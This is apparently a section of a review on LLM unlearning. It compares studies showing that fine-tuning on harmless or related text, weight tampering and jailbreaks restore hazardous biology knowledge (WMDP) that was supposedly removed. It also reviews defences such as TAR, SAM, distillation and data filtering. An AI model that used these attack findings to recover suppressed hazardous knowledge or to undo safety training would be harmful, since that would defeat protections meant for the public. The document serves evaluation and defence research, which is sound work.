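In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (February 2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared how well eight unlearning methods held up under attack. The methods included gradient difference, RMU and defences intended to survive tampering. They subjected each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with these methods, to five attacks through the prompt and six tampering attacks, which alter a model's weights or activations. They ran a similar comparison on eight models trained for refusal and one trained for compliance, and every safety-trained model was vulnerable to tampering.

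The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows the best version from each of five methods, before and after the most successful attack of each type. The last column gives the MT-Bench score for conversation, out of 10. The original model scored 7.8.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
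| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR (tamper attack resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before any attack, representation rerouting, which redirects a model's activations on hazardous text, best balanced reducing hazardous knowledge with preserving ability. Tampering then restored nearly all of the knowledge. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the only method that resisted tampering well, but the TAR model could barely write fluently. Among the models that stayed usable, RMU resisted tampering best, but its hazardous knowledge score still rose to 57%.

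All the fine-tuning attacks used 16 or fewer steps, or weight updates. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks trained on biology papers from the forget set, which could contain answers, so the design does less than Hu's to rule out reteaching. The speed partly makes up for this, because a model is unlikely to learn a field of biology from scratch in one update.

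Che and colleagues propose tampering as a test even for models whose weights stay private. Testers who search for dangerous prompts can only show that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst prompt they found. They can't try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Tampering is meant to work like the tests in which engineers put a heavier load on a building than it should ever bear. In the experiments, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried private attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the models.

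This pattern comes from one set of experiments, and the exceptions show that fine-tuning does not give a guaranteed upper limit. Most of the 65 models are also successive snapshots from eight training runs on the same base model, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent cases.

### Where the studies agree

The studies cite each other as parts of the same argument. Hu and colleagues say that later work by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger had findings similar to their own. Łucki and colleagues cite Hu's group for the finding that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, and say that Deeb and Roger's results support their own view that current methods obfuscate knowledge. Deeb and Roger classify the attacks by Hu's and Łucki's groups as small-scale relearning and their own as medium-scale, and expect the results to be highly correlated. Che and colleagues cite all four earlier papers.

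| Study | What the attacker trained on | Could it teach the answers? | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Background on 15 WMDP questions | Only if answers got past the filter | RMU model from 30.9% to 48.1% (originally 51.8%) |
| Lynch and colleagues | Excerpts from three of the novels | Yes, some of them | Familiarity close to the original model's |
| Łucki and colleagues | Ten retain-set examples | Hardly | RMU model from 29.9% to 61.6% (originally 64.4%) |
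| Deeb and Roger | Facts independent of the tested ones | Hardly | Recovery rate of at least 88% for pretrained facts |
| Che and colleagues | Up to 128 texts, some from the forget set | Possibly some | RMU model from 26% to 57% (originally 70%) |

The five studies agree that a model can fail a test after unlearning and still hold much of the knowledge, and that training on harmless or independent data can be enough to show this. They agree most strongly about RMU on multiple-choice questions, where four studies with different training data all recovered most of the lost accuracy. The studies aren't wholly independent, since Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on both the first and the last of the four compared here with Hu's. None of the five used a model with more than about eight billion parameters.

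The biggest exception in Hu's own results was an RMU model that regained its multiple-choice accuracy but could still hardly write an answer. The later studies also don't resolve this exception, because Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues all measured the success of fine-tuning by multiple choice. Their results strengthen the case that RMU leaves the knowledge in the weights, but they don't show how easily an attacker could get a usable written answer from the model.

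## How later researchers explained, contested and answered the finding

Hu and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at ICLR in April 2025. Later researchers have mostly accepted the result, and they either argue about why relearning works or try to build methods that withstand it.

Some later researchers dropped the restriction to harmless text that made the attack "benign". In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) cite Hu's group for the threat, but by default they fine-tune on samples from the forget set itself. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) also train on forget-set data in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. This is a sensible test because a defence ought to withstand the stronger attack, but we learn little from it about attacks that use harmless text.

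The meaning of "obfuscation" has also shifted. Hu's group uses the word for any method that leaves the knowledge in the weights, while Sun, Manakul and colleagues, in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use it for methods that inject wrong or irrelevant information to obscure what a model knows.

### Why harmless text brings knowledge back

Hu's group thinks related text restores dangerous facts because the model learned the two together. Yoon and colleagues, in their ICLR 2026 paper, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic.

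Besides rerunning the BLUR tests, Yoon and colleagues ran an experiment on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. Each test question described one of the ten, for instance by place and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name. The researchers then compared two relearning sets. One contained all the other questions about the same ten authors, and the other contained questions that asked for the full names of authors other than those ten, in much the same words as the test.

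They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits that turn one string into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of edits and $|s|$ is the length of a string. Identical strings score 1. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

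The name questions brought back more of the forgotten names after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors never restored a name, even though those questions contain the tested names. Name questions about other authors did so within a few updates. Hu's rules would have excluded the same-author questions for giving away the answers. These questions may have failed because they put the name near the start of a sentence, whereas in the test the model must produce it at the end of an answer.

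Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). As unlearning went on, the model got worse at the template faster than at the name. On their account, the model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. Once questions about other authors restored the opening words, the model could produce the name again.

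Their remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that the answers no longer depend on one template. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased set, relearning brought back no names. The model also forgot in fewer steps, which did less damage to the rest of its knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31 out of 1, which is low but better than the 0.16 it scored after unlearning the original questions. Paraphrasing takes little work, but it suits TOFU unusually well because TOFU's questions are so uniform. The hazardous forget set for WMDP consists of research papers, which don't share a single template.

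The sentence-form account is less convincing on BLUR. Yoon and colleagues report a similarity to the test questions of 0.22 for the most closely related WMDP text and 0.18 for lorem ipsum. Since lorem ipsum is pseudo-Latin and the questions are in English, these scores probably reflect little more than chance matches between letters.

A third explanation is that unlearning adds a single mechanism that hides a whole class of facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier argument by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. If so, any training that removes the wrapper will expose everything underneath, including facts unrelated to the training text.

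Each account explains some results better than the others. The association account fits Hu's test with name strings, in which "Mark" returned more readily the more often it had followed "Anthony". It also fits the German background text, which restored most of the lost WMDP accuracy despite looking little like the English questions. The sentence-form account fits TOFU and another of Hu's name tests, in which lists of women's names brought back "Anthony Mark" in 20% of trials, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in 9%, no better than gibberish. The wrapper account fits Deeb and Roger's recovery of dates from unrelated dates. It also fits a finding by O'Brien and colleagues that training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in Che's comparison).

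The wrapper account may also explain why gibberish failed on WMDP for Hu's group when ten loosely related texts, taken from general biology papers, worked for Łucki's. Ataee and Triantafillou's measurements show that RMU damages a model's handling of harmless biology as well as hazardous biology, so training on such papers counteracts that damage directly. Training on gibberish does not push the model to process biology normally again. The comparison is loose, though, because Łucki's most dramatic recovery was from RMU, which alters a few layers, and Hu's gibberish test used gradient ascent.

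The three accounts may be compatible. If so, relearning text works when it involves whatever the unlearning method suppressed, which could be a stock phrase in TOFU and a whole field of science in WMDP.

### The missing baseline

Hu's group could not compare its WMDP models with a model that had never learned the hazardous material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made that kind of comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain.

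Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They chose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set and applied a range of unlearning methods. A classifier they retrained from scratch without those 500 pictures labelled about half of them correctly, and so did several of the unlearned classifiers.

Siddiqui's team then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several methods, including SCRUB and circuit breaking. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50%, which showed that it had learned nothing about those pictures from the retain set. The unlearned classifiers must therefore have kept information about them.

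The contrast appeared only with unusual pictures. A classifier labels a typical aeroplane correctly whether or not it has seen that picture before, so there is nothing to recover. WMDP probably has both questions that a model might work out from general biology and questions that require obscure facts. Correct answers to the obscure questions after relearning would be better evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, since it could get the others right without having kept the answers.

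The result may not apply directly to language models. The attackers had nearly the whole training set, not a handful of articles. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the classifier had never trained on, so familiar data may be especially effective at restoring what the model learned alongside it. Unlearning a topic is also a vaguer task than unlearning 500 pictures.

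Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on small language models. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The fine-tuning itself taught Korean, but the comparison accounts for this because both models received the same training. The researchers found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division. So a model can behave like one that never learned a skill and still have traces of the skill in its weights.

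O'Brien's group came closest to providing the control that Hu's WMDP test lacked, a model that had never learned the hazardous knowledge. To study data filtering, they removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models largely resisted learning the material even when fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Hu's models are therefore unlikely to have learned all the answers they regained from general background on 15 questions.

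The same experiments also give a reason for caution about WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, close to the 47.8% that Hu's gradient-ascent model reached after relearning. When O'Brien's group trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores often rose. The group suspects that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. Shortcuts may also explain some of the multiple-choice gain in Hu's experiment. They are a less likely explanation for Łucki's RMU model, which climbed to 61.6%, and they can't explain Hu's written answers, where the model had no options to choose from.

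### Attempts to make forgetting last

Fan and colleagues tried to improve unlearning itself. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights a short distance, so they looked for weights from which a short move in any direction would not bring the knowledge back. Their training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell_f$ is a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The term $\delta$ is the most damaging change that an attacker could make within a distance $\rho$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). To a first approximation, it replaces the forget loss with

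$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|,$$

which penalizes a steep slope and so favours flat regions of the loss.

The table shows Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology questions after Fan and colleagues attacked it with samples from the forget set.

| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
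| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM helped a great deal against the lightest attack but much less against one using 60 samples. It lowered the MMLU score from 44% to 42%, but NPO had already caused most of the decline, since Łucki's group measured 58% for the original Zephyr. In Lee's experiments on language and arithmetic, SAM's protection also weakened considerably as relearning continued.

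Lee and colleagues tried a more drastic method, distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating another model's outputs. They suppressed the unwanted skill with an existing unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model copied the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting its weights. In some tests it relearned the skill about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

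Training a new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set its weights to

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest, this matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

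Those figures come from small models that Lee's group trained for the experiment. On WMDP they used Gemma-2-2B and a milder version of the method. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

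Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem by keeping the hazardous material out of training. O'Brien and colleagues searched the data for terms associated with hazardous biology. In their simplest version, they dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. They also tried passing flagged documents to a small classifier, which let them keep many harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

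The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a better-funded attacker could train for much longer. Filtering also can't protect models that have already been trained. Filtered models can still use facts they never learned if someone supplies them. They did well on questions about hazardous biology when O'Brien's group put a paper's abstract containing the answer in the prompt.

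Some leading developers have publicly mentioned efforts to filter harmful content from their pretraining data. But when O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025, none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they tested the result.

### Stress tests in 2026

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a paper that circulated in 2026 ahead of publication, tested five unlearning methods with WMDP++, an extension of WMDP. They tried to extract the forgotten knowledge with jailbreaks and with helpful context in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. They also asked 100 harmless but expert questions in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The biology results for Llama-3-8B were:

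| Method | Hazardous questions | After best jailbreak | Harmless nearby questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% |

SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, and OrthoGrad is another recent method. The unlearned models scored similarly when asked directly, but jailbreaks recovered much of the knowledge from all of them except the RMU model. That model resisted the jailbreaks, but it did no better on harmless questions closely related to the forgotten subject than on hazardous ones. RMU did less damage to Zephyr, which answered 47% of the harmless questions, down from 98%, and 36% of the hazardous ones after the most effective jailbreak. GPT-5.2 wrote the harmless questions, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity,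 so the exact biology figures are less certain than the general pattern.

Diamant and colleagues describe RMU's result as "robust erasure". This overstates the result, because Hu, Łucki and Che had all restored much of an RMU model's accuracy by fine-tuning. The result does show that prompts can fail to elicit knowledge that is still in a model's weights.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested what happens when attackers can change the weights. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, searching for the most effective settings for each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74, including on the five models with added defences such as circuit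 breaking and TAR.

TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, not whether it still has the hazardous knowledge, and Hossain and colleagues did not test models trained on filtered data. But their results give reason for caution about any defence that only its developers have tested. They cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers usually break the defences within several hundred. Fan's, Lee's and O'Brien's groups all tested their own methods.

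### When users cannot fine-tune

The case for unlearning is stronger when a company keeps its weights private and does not sell fine-tuning. Its users can only write prompts, and RMU withstood prompts fairly well in WMDP++. The company can also filter prompts, which Hu's group conceded would be a simple defence. A dangerous question that got past the filter would reach a model that struggled to answer it.

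Suppression can stop a model from using hazardous information given in the prompt, which filtering the training data cannot do. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models stopped answering hazardous questions correctly even with the answer in the prompt. None of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text, but only a user with access to fine-tuning could carry out that attack.

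Critics can reply that companies do sell fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider such as OpenAI could reject training data on a forbidden subject, but would find it much harder to spot data that resembles the forgotten material only in sentence structure. Rejecting everything suspicious would drive away honest customers. O'Brien's experiment with Wikipedia articles suggests that those customers could also undo the protection by accident.

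Even if nobody fine-tunes the model, unlearning has to work better than a filter to be worth using, because a filter leaves the model's abilities intact. In Thaker's tests on WMDP biology, RMU lowered accuracy further than the filter did. But Diamant's group found that after RMU, Llama-3-8B could no longer answer safe questions about neighbouring biology, and a company that chose RMU might see the same result.
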